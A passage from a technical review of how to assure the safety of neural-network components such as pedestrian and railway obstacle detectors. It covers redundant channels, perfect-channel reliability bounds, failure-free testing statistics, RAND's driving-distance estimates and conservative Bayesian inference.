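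*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives some sense of how much correlation can matter, though it concerns a different field, security software in which language models carry out a series of steps. Two of the steps each fail 5% of the time. If they were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of runs, but with the measured correlation both fail in 1.67%, or 6.7 times as many. Because the steps were not redundant, a run failed if either step did, and the correlation reduced the share of failed runs from 9.75% to 8.33%. The same correlation would be harmful in a pair of detectors that are supposed to cover for each other.

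Different kinds of sensors should fail together less often than two cameras. A radar does not depend on light, so dark clothes on an unlit road should affect it much less. But a parked van can hide a child from both a camera and a lidar. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly says that technical separation can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults, whereas using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the common causes of performance limitations but not eliminate them.

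### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use the redundancy argument to derive an hourly failure rate. Their system detects obstacles ahead of an unstaffed freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when something is on it. They set the limit for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the figure for SIL 3, arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

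The system has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and they have separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. A second voter compares the three modules and brakes the train unless they agree, so the train runs into an obstacle only if all three modules miss it.

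Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how likely it is that a network still overlooks some class of obstacle images. They divide the images that the network labels as obstacles into classes, so that one can gradually change any image into any other in its class while the network still labels every image in between as an obstacle. Engineers then draw random photographs of obstacles until every class has come up. The number of draws this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem. For example, rolling a die until all six faces have appeared takes 14.7 rolls on average.

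The engineers next suppose that the network misses another, hidden group of obstacles. They calculate how many photographs they need to draw for a high probability of including an obstacle from this group. If they draw that many and find none, they conclude, with the corresponding confidence, that no such group exists. The classes help show that the tests have exercised the whole network, but they don't make a rare group easier to find. If the group makes up one obstacle in 10,000, the engineers still need about 46,000 independent photographs for a 99% chance of drawing at least one member.

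For the hazard rate, they assume an error probability for each channel instead of measuring one. Published results suggested to them that neither kind of channel could get below 2%, and their example uses 4%. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Both channels of a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
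3. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade the images, twice in 24 hours, which gives 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ hazards per hour.

The result is about 300 times better than the limit. By the same arithmetic, a single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from multiplying failure probabilities, which is valid only if all six channels fail independently.

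To check independence within a module, Gleirscher and colleagues would determine which pixels each channel relied on for its result and use a standard statistical test to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. This seems a poor test, because two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, which would make the two sets related. Detectors that rely on different pixels can also fail together. For example, if one recognises a fallen tree by its outline and the other by its bark, dusk could hide both features.

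Counting joint misses would be more direct. At 4% each, two independent channels would both miss about 16 obstacles in 10,000, which engineers could check. The three modules, if independent, would all miss only one obstacle in 240 million, which is too rare to check this way. Gleirscher and colleagues assume the modules are independent because they have different training and different software. If one in 1,300 of a module's misses were common to all three, those misses alone would reach the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 1% were common, the rate would be 13 times the limit.

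They do allow for one common cause of failure across the channels, bad weather. They expect at least one channel to recognise fog or a sandstorm from images without discernible shapes, and the train then makes an emergency stop. They also assume that developing the ordinary software and hardware to SIL 4 leaves no significant faults in them.

The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues would certify the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for errors left over from training. A longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), concludes that driverless freight and metro trains of this design can be certified, but that the safety of driverless high-speed passenger trains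 cannot yet be convincingly assured.

### A simple channel beside the network

The second channel can be a system so simple that it may never fail, rather than another detector with a failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse such a channel alongside a complex one that will certainly fail sometimes. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

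Littlewood and Rushby call channel B perfect if it would never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it operated. Nobody can be certain of that, so they give B a probability of being imperfect. Let p be the probability that the network in channel A fails on a demand, and q the probability that B is imperfect. If A works, the system is safe. If A fails and B is perfect, B makes the system safe. That leaves only the case in which A fails and B is imperfect, and for this case they assume the worst, that B fails whenever A does. Therefore

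P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p × q

Engineers may multiply the probability that the network fails by the probability that channel B is imperfect, though they couldn't multiply the failure probabilities of two networks. In the earlier example, each network missed 0.2% of pedestrians overall. But if the first network has missed a particular pedestrian, the scene is probably a hard one, and the chance that the second network misses the same person rises to about 5%. Channel B is imperfect if there is any demand on which it would fail, and whether such a demand exists was settled before the car met this pedestrian. Learning that the scene is hard therefore doesn't change the probability that B has a flaw somewhere.

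Assessors don't know p and q exactly, and their estimates of the two may be linked. If the network fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors may suspect that channel B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this shared doubt with a separate term, C, the probability of a cause that makes both channels fail, and the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p × q. With their example values of p = 10⁻³, q = 10⁻² and C = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

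C soon limits the total. Improving both p and q to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a figure below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so a better network would not justify a lower claim under that guidance.

The product p × q is also unlikely to match the failure rate of any fleet of cars with identical software. Suppose p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², so that the product is 10⁻⁵. There is a 99% chance that channel B is perfect and covers every failure of the network, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case up to one demand in 1,000 could fail in every car. A manufacturer might reasonably regard this risk as worse than a steady failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

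Burns and Littlewood extended the bound to systems that run continuously, where p becomes a failure rate per hour. If the simple channel has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system's failure rate is at most a thousandth of the complex channel's. They applied the bound to programs that must meet deadlines. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later considered a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

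### What the simple channel must be able to do

Channel B must be able to prevent the accident without help from the network. For the pedestrian detector, it might be a short program that applies the brakes whenever radar detects an object within stopping distance. Engineers could specify that program completely and prove that its code meets the specification, which would support a small q. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for software with thorough analysis and proof.

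The difficulty is that the radar may detect a child between two parked cars on one occasion and miss the child on another. Radar detection therefore has a failure rate, and a proof about the program doesn't change that. Littlewood and Rushby likewise note that how well a monitored quantity reflects the real event varies between demands. They treat this as a matter of reliability, to which the notion of perfection doesn't apply. If the radar misses 1% of pedestrians, and mostly the same ones as the network, the system again has two fallible channels whose failures overlap by an unknown amount. The bound is thus much easier to apply to a shutdown system that reads a temperature than to one that has to detect people.

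The channel should also check the safety condition itself rather than repeat the requirements of the system it protects. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was issuing correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate device was monitoring for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a monitor that checks whether the fuel is properly distributed among the tanks. A car would have a similar flaw if its network could override the radar whenever the network reported high confidence that the road was clear.

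False alarms limit what the simple channel can do, because either channel can stop the car. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. The resulting reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. A radar channel that braked hard for every metal object on a motorway would be dangerous too. Engineers can limit it to large objects very close ahead, but it will then miss some of the pedestrians it was meant to catch.

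In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the network and a verified safety layer cooperate more closely. The paper builds on a design that assumes the safety layer never fails within its verified domain, so q is zero there. The new design lets this layer use information from the network, so it drops that assumption. A theorem shows that the original protection against network failures still holds if the layer's use of this information meets an independence condition.

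Both channels also need a safe state to fall back on, such as a stationary train or a shut-down reactor. An aircraft in flight has none, so the simple channel usually acts as a monitor that disconnects the faulty system and lets another take over. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines suggest that a level A function can consist of a level C operating channel with a level A monitor. A network restricted to level C, as in the draft standard ED-324, could in principle contribute to a more critical function this way, if engineers can find something simple for the monitor to check.

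## How much failure-free testing a claimed rate requires

Once engineers have given a network an error budget, they need evidence that it stays within that budget. The simplest evidence to analyse is a test with no failures. A short failure-free test proves little, since a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 still has an 82% chance of detecting all of the first 200. The required test length depends on the failure rate the engineers want to claim and how much doubt they will accept.

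### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the detector fails on each demand with probability p, regardless of earlier outcomes. The probability of n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, this falls from 82% at 200 demands to 5% at 3,000. A detector with a failure probability of 0.001 or higher would therefore complete 3,000 demands without a failure at most 5% of the time. If the detector passes this test, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.001.

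For any confidence level C, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0 and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, the test needs about 3/p demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. The same rule applies to a function that runs continuously, with hours instead of demands.

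A test with failures can still support the claim if it is longer. With one failure, the engineers need the n at which a detector with failure probability p would have at most one failure only 5% of the time. That n is 4.7/p, and it rises to 6.3/p for two failures. The last column of the table assumes that the rate is per hour and that 100 systems run day and night without a failure.

| Rate to show | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% | Two failures, 95% | Time for 100 systems (no failures, 95%) |
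| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁵ | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁷ | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 340 years |
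| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁹ | 3,400 years |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same failure-free figures for the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, which run from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ per demand and from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. They describe 95% confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the claim is true. Strictly, it means that an inadequate detector would fail the test at least 19 times out of 20. The probability that this detector is good enough also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

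Engineers should decide how many failures to allow before the test begins. If they plan for 3,000 failure-free demands, see one failure, and then extend the test to 4,700, a detector with a failure probability of 0.001 has two chances to pass, and it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Rules of thumb can also mislead. According to STAT COE (2013), a US defence centre for test methods, a popular rule for reliability tests is to test for three times the required mean time between failures and allow one failure. This rule gives only 80% confidence.

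### What the rule assumes

The failure probability has to stay the same during the test and afterwards. For the detector, this requires frozen weights and the same operational profile in the test as in use, so a summer test supports a claim only about summer. Butler and Finelli point out that if the probability varies over time, engineers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing.

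The demands must also be independent, and successive images of one pedestrian are not. When software combines several images, its response to each one also depends on what it has stored from earlier ones. If the software regularly returns to a defined starting state, Ladkin and Littlewood propose treating everything it receives between one reset and the next as a single input. For the aircraft sign detector, a whole approach to a sign would then count as one demand, provided that the software keeps nothing from the previous sign.

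Ladkin and Littlewood also require that engineers detect every failure. If reviewers notice only nine in ten of the pedestrians that the detector misses, a test record with no observed failures has to be about 11% longer to support the same claim. The true correction is probably larger, because the people who label the test scenes are likely to overlook some of the same pedestrians on unlit roads that the network misses.

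### Fifteen billion kilometres for ASIL D

The hardware target for ASIL D is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To show with 95% confidence that the pedestrian detector meets this target, engineers would need to test it for 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure, or 15 billion km at an average of 50 km/h. If the fault tree leaves only 3 FIT for the detector, as in the earlier braking example, the distance rises to 50 billion km.

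Engineers calculate a chip's failure rate from published base rates instead of demonstrating it through failure-free testing. Nobody has published base rates for the weights of a pedestrian detector, so treating the network as hardware means adopting the target for chips without the method that makes it practical.

Even 15 billion km might not be enough, because a detector that only just met the target would average three failures over that distance and have a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the rate the engineers want to claim.

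A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, together cover 3 × 10⁸ hours annually. But the manufacturer would have to sell the cars first, so the public would take the risk before the manufacturer had the evidence.

### Life testing and debugging

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the best-known calculation of this kind in 1993. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission, a level aircraft controls might have to meet. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. In a life test, where engineers run copies of the system under real operating conditions and record when they fail, a single copy would take 1.14 million years to fail on average. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

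One failure is also weak evidence. If engineers stop at the first failure and set the pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5% of the time, they will accept a system ten times worse than required about 60% of the time. Reducing that 60% to 1% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli thought fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that engineers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Copying a neural network costs almost nothing, and 10,000 computers is no longer an extraordinary number. The main expense is now the inputs, because each copy needs its own realistic, correctly labeled scenes.

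Testing faster than real time helps only if the system seldom receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same requirement, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs the system receives in use | Expected test time |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
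| 1 per month | 16 days |

The application determines which row applies. For example, an aircraft control system reads its sensors at least ten times a second. The lower rows are optimistic, because a system that receives inputs less often usually takes longer to process each one, and somebody or something has to check every output.

Reliability-growth models are another way to try to save testing time. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and continue testing. A statistical model then extrapolates the improvement to the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first bug fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. A fitted curve implied that each further fix would divide the probability by about four.

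At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes. But bugs become rarer as testing goes on, and finding the 23rd would take about 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years. For the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. So even on the generous assumption that the curve holds far beyond the data, the models don't make the required rate achievable through testing in practice.

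Data from real projects follow a similar pattern. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the debugging of a command and control system. The total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 71 times after 130, so each gain in reliability required more testing than the last. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

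Littlewood's more basic objection for safety-critical software is that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, and the history before the fix contains no information about that fault. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the repair. By this rule, a tester who retrained the detector after 14 billion failure-free kilometres would have to restart from zero.

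### What a clean record predicts

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a failure-free record implies about a system's future. Their answer, as Littlewood summarises it, is that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ hours before it fails.

A short Bayesian calculation gives this result. Suppose that before the test, the engineers consider every possible failure rate λ equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so a clean test makes high rates less plausible by that factor. Averaging the probability of surviving a further t hours over the remaining possibilities gives

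P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 hours without one is 50%, compared with 91% for another 100 hours and 99% for another 10. To bring the probability of failure in the next 10 hours down to 10⁻⁹, the failure-free test time t₀ has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli obtained.

For the fleet of a million cars, one year without a dangerous failure would support the ASIL D rate with 95% confidence. By this formula, though, the fleet would have only an even chance of a second year without one. Both can be true because the rate is per hour for a single car, and the fleet drives a great many hours. The formula also depends on the starting assumption that all rates are equally plausible, and engineers with good reasons to expect a low rate would get a better prediction.

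### Test-driving against the human record

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, gives the most widely known figures for cars. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Under the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

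That figure assumes a perfect test. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars that sometimes fail would have to drive.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
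| Rate lower than the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For the second row, estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The last row requires an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement of 20%. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

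These distances depend on several assumptions, most of which make the task look easier than it is. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known and constant, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They use the rate for all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose rate was about 20 times higher. Without motorcycles, the human rate would be lower and the required distance longer. The calculation also treats deaths as independent events, although one crash can kill several people. It applies only if the cars' performance does not change during the test.

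Two of the assumptions can be relaxed. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would reduce the required distance from 275 million miles to 64 million. The assumed fleet of 100 cars was larger than any that existed at the time, but Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks.

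The safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent crashes from becoming fatal in driverless cars. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. This is a sensible way to get evidence early, but it assumes that about the same proportion of crashes would be fatal with driverless cars as with human drivers. A network that rarely hits other cars but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian would break that assumption, because seat belts don't protect pedestrians.

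Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where its benchmark for human drivers predicts 58. The 95% upper limit for three events is about eight, so chance cannot explain the difference. This supports a claim about serious crashes but doesn't establish the rate of deaths, which RAND asked about, because Waymo's published figure combines deaths with serious injuries.

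The comparison also covers a whole car with many sensors, so it doesn't give a failure rate for any one network. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving, under 4% of the 3 × 10⁸ hours that the zero-failure rule requires for ASIL D.

### Claiming no rate at all

The software framing avoids this problem, because engineers who don't claim a failure rate don't need millions of hours of testing to support one. Butler and Finelli's conclusion supports this framing. If nobody can measure very low failure rates, demanding a measurement is pointless, and confidence in life-critical software has to come from something else.

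Littlewood replies that the rate exists whether or not anyone claims it. The 1992 aviation guidelines that preceded DO-178C already set no failure rate for software. Littlewood writes that readers can only assume the recommended practices somehow justify a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for flight-critical software. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. There is little data on how reliable the products of a given process are, and even good data would give only an average, from which a new program might differ.

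Ladkin and Littlewood find a similar gap in IEC 61508. The standard assigns a reliability requirement to a safety function, and the software that performs the function must inherit part of it. Yet the standard requires developers only to follow recommended methods, not to show that the software achieves the inherited rate. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine but know of very few.

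Leaving out the rate can also lead engineers to improve the wrong part of a system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives an example from the British defence laboratory Dstl. An accident happens if a program and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. Analysts often enter an implausibly low rate for software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third part appear to be the only one worth improving. If the program's real rate is 10⁻², it and the mechanical part both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴, contributing ten times as much risk as the third part.

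Defenders of the software framing can cite the record of safety-critical software, but only for programs whose developers had removed every error they knew of. Ashmore cites the large amount of such software in service as evidence that process-based methods work. Littlewood agrees that recent airliners have borne out the claims engineers made for them in advance, but adds that equally competent engineers launched the Ariane 5 rocket that failed. A pedestrian detector enters service with known errors, so its developers can't use this record as evidence for it.

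### Where the testing is affordable

The hardware framing works well for modest rates. To claim 10⁻³ failures per demand with 99% confidence, engineers need about 4,600 failure-free demands. To claim 10⁻⁴, they need about 46,000. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands on the main shutdown system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A shutdown system suits this method because it acts only on rare, separate occasions, and engineers can simulate many such occasions in a short time.

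The test came after the station was licensed. The tests available to the licensing experts were intensive but did not represent real demands, so they could not support a direct claim. The experts considered them alongside other evidence and agreed that the combined evidence justified a claim of 10⁻³, though the original requirement had been 10⁻⁴. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ was enough.

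Automated testing can support claims of lower failure rates when a computer can check the program's outputs. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, including a comparison with the specification. At that speed, one core would complete the 4.6 million tests for 10⁻⁶ per demand in four hours. For continuously running software, a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour would take 4.6 million hours of testing, or 525 years on one machine.

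A network detector can't use most of this speed because its test scenes have to come from the real world, but some networks need only a modest rate. The aircraft sign detector may lose at most 2 signs in 10,000. By the zero-failure rule, 15,000 independent approaches without a lost sign would show this with 95% confidence. At two signs per flight, that is about 7,500 flights, which a small airline could record in a few months. The main difficulty would be making the approaches independent. Suppose the airline visits the same 300 signs 50 times each, and one sign in 1,000 has a faded design that the network never recognises. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 signs has that design, so the system could pass all 15,000 approaches while losing signs elsewhere at five times the permitted rate.

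## Ways to support a low failure rate with less testing

The zero-failure rule requires 3/p failure-free demands if the test record is the only evidence and the tests follow ordinary use, in which most demands are easy. Engineers often have other evidence, such as a proof of part of the network's behaviour, good reasons to trust its development, or rough knowledge of where it fails. Any of these can replace some testing, but only under assumptions that the remaining tests don't check.

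### Proof for most inputs, tests for the rest

Suppose engineers prove that a small braking controller is correct for every combination of distance and speed within certain limits. Let u be the share of the operational profile that lies outside those limits. The controller can fail only on that share, so its failure probability is

p = u × (failure probability outside the limits)

If u is 0.01 and the engineers want to show that p is below 10⁻⁴, they only have to show that the controller fails on fewer than one in 100 demands outside the limits. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 3/0.01 = 300 failure-free demands, compared with 30,000 drawn from ordinary use. In general, the number of demands needed falls from about 3/p to 3u/p.

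All 300 demands have to come from outside the limits, in the same proportions as in real traffic. If the engineers collect them by driving around, only one demand in 100 qualifies, so they need about 30,000 demands to get 300. The proof saves them from checking the other 29,700 outputs, but it doesn't reduce the driving. The saving is larger if they can set up the unproved situations directly, on a test track or in a simulator.

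The engineers also have to estimate u, which they can do from recorded inputs without knowing the correct outputs, because they only need to count the inputs outside the limits. If 100 of 10,000 independent recordings are outside them, u is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. (The estimate of u and the test result can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined claim has only about 90% confidence.) But the recordings might come from a city, while the customers drive mostly on motorways, where u is 5%. The same 300 tests would then support a failure probability no lower than 5 × 10⁻⁴.

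This method barely helps with the pedestrian detector, because new street photographs almost never fall inside the small neighbourhoods that proofs can cover. As a result, u is nearly 1 and 3u/p is nearly 3/p.

The stable output must also be correct. Before engineers can count a neighbourhood of images as verified, they need the correct label for the photograph at its centre and a reason to think that label also applies to all the images around it.

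For the second point, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) relies on an earlier observation that, in several image datasets, images with different labels were at least 2r apart, where r was three to seven times the radius that robustness researchers commonly use. This assumption seems reasonable for clear photographs, but it fails for a dark shape behind a parked van at dusk, because the same image can show either a person or a rubbish bag.

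### Combining a prior belief with a clean record

Engineers usually know something about a system's likely failure rate before they test it, but rarely enough to give a probability for every possible rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only three numbers, which they illustrate with deaths per mile in driverless cars:

- the engineering goal ε, which is the rate the developers aimed for
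- the confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal
- a floor, which is the lowest rate any car could have, given that a tyre can burst however good the software is

Infinitely many sets of starting probabilities fit these three numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses whichever of them gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. Suppose the car has driven n miles without a death, and the claim is that its rate is at most p. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal has a rate of exactly ε, which makes its clean record as unlikely as possible. A car that misses the goal has a rate just above p, so that it violates the claim while being as likely as possible to produce a clean record. Bayes' theorem then gives

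confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For 95% confidence, solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND study's question of whether driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They set the engineering goal at a hundredth of that rate. The table includes their results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other rows follow from the formula.

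| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | none |

RAND's figure was 275 million miles, so CBI reduces testing only if the engineers are initially at least about 50% confident. The last row requires no driving, because anyone who is 95% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is also 95% sure that it is at least as safe. At 90% prior confidence, the road test only has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. Most of the final confidence then comes from the prior belief, so the evidence for that belief deserves at least as much scrutiny as the mileage.

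Zhao and colleagues would base the belief on how many similar systems, after similar verification, turned out to be free of safety faults. They expect the best support to come from safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as the simple second channel that Littlewood and Rushby analysed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend formal procedures in which experts turn their judgement of test results and development quality into probabilities, as in American nuclear risk assessments.

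None of this would justify 90% confidence that the pedestrian detector alone has a very low failure rate, because its developers already know that it gets one image in 500 wrong. CBI is better suited to a whole car with a well-verified backup, but even there it reduces testing only modestly. With 90% confidence in a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, the failure-free distance needed for the ASIL D target falls from 15 billion km to 3.8 billion km. No amount of driving can support a claim of a failure rate below the engineering goal, because the engineers have stated no belief about lower rates.

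A single failure greatly increases the distance required. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles with 90% prior confidence, a manufacturer needs about 190 million miles without a death. With one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs 3.9 billion. This is because the death changes the worst case, in which a car that meets the goal now has a rate right at the floor, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal. Lowering the floor by a factor of ten adds another 560 million miles, and no distance is enough if the floor is zero.

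A failure log with too little detail can make an assessor overconfident. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The distinction makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. After one failure, it matters if the assessor has stated a lower bound only on the total failure probability. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, a finite number of further correct decisions restores 95% confidence. When the type is recorded, no number is enough, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a monitor meeting its goal never fails in that way. If the assessor states a separate lower bound for each type of failure, a finite number is enough again.

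Retraining also weakens the argument. Zhao and colleagues suppose that one version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim about human drivers, and that the manufacturer then replaces it with a new version. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million miles of its own. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed with no earlier version's record to draw on. The new version needs more miles because it is supported only by the 80% belief that it is no worse than the old one, whereas the old version was supported by a 90% belief that it met its engineering goal.

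### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues, whose definition of reliability Pai cites, estimate a network's failure probability by grouping similar inputs. They divide the input space into small cells and replace the sum over single inputs, Σ P(x) · e(x), with a sum over cells:

failure probability = Σ Pᵢ · eᵢ, summed over every cell i

Here Pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the proportion of the inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The calculation goes as follows:

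1. Make the cells smaller than the distance r, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate Pᵢ from recorded inputs, which don't need labels. Each recorded input contributes a small bell curve around itself, and the curves add up to a smooth estimate of the operational profile.
3. Find the correct label for each cell. If the cell contains labelled data, use their label. If it is empty, use the output that the network itself gives most often there. If the cell contains conflicting labels, set eᵢ to 1.
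4. Estimate eᵢ in the remaining cells by running the network on random points in each cell.
5. Add up the products, and combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper confidence bound.

The first example is a Siemens Mobility challenge in which a network must classify points on a square. Dong and colleagues also made two similar datasets, one with sparse training data and one with dense.

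| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Estimate from the cells | 97.5% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

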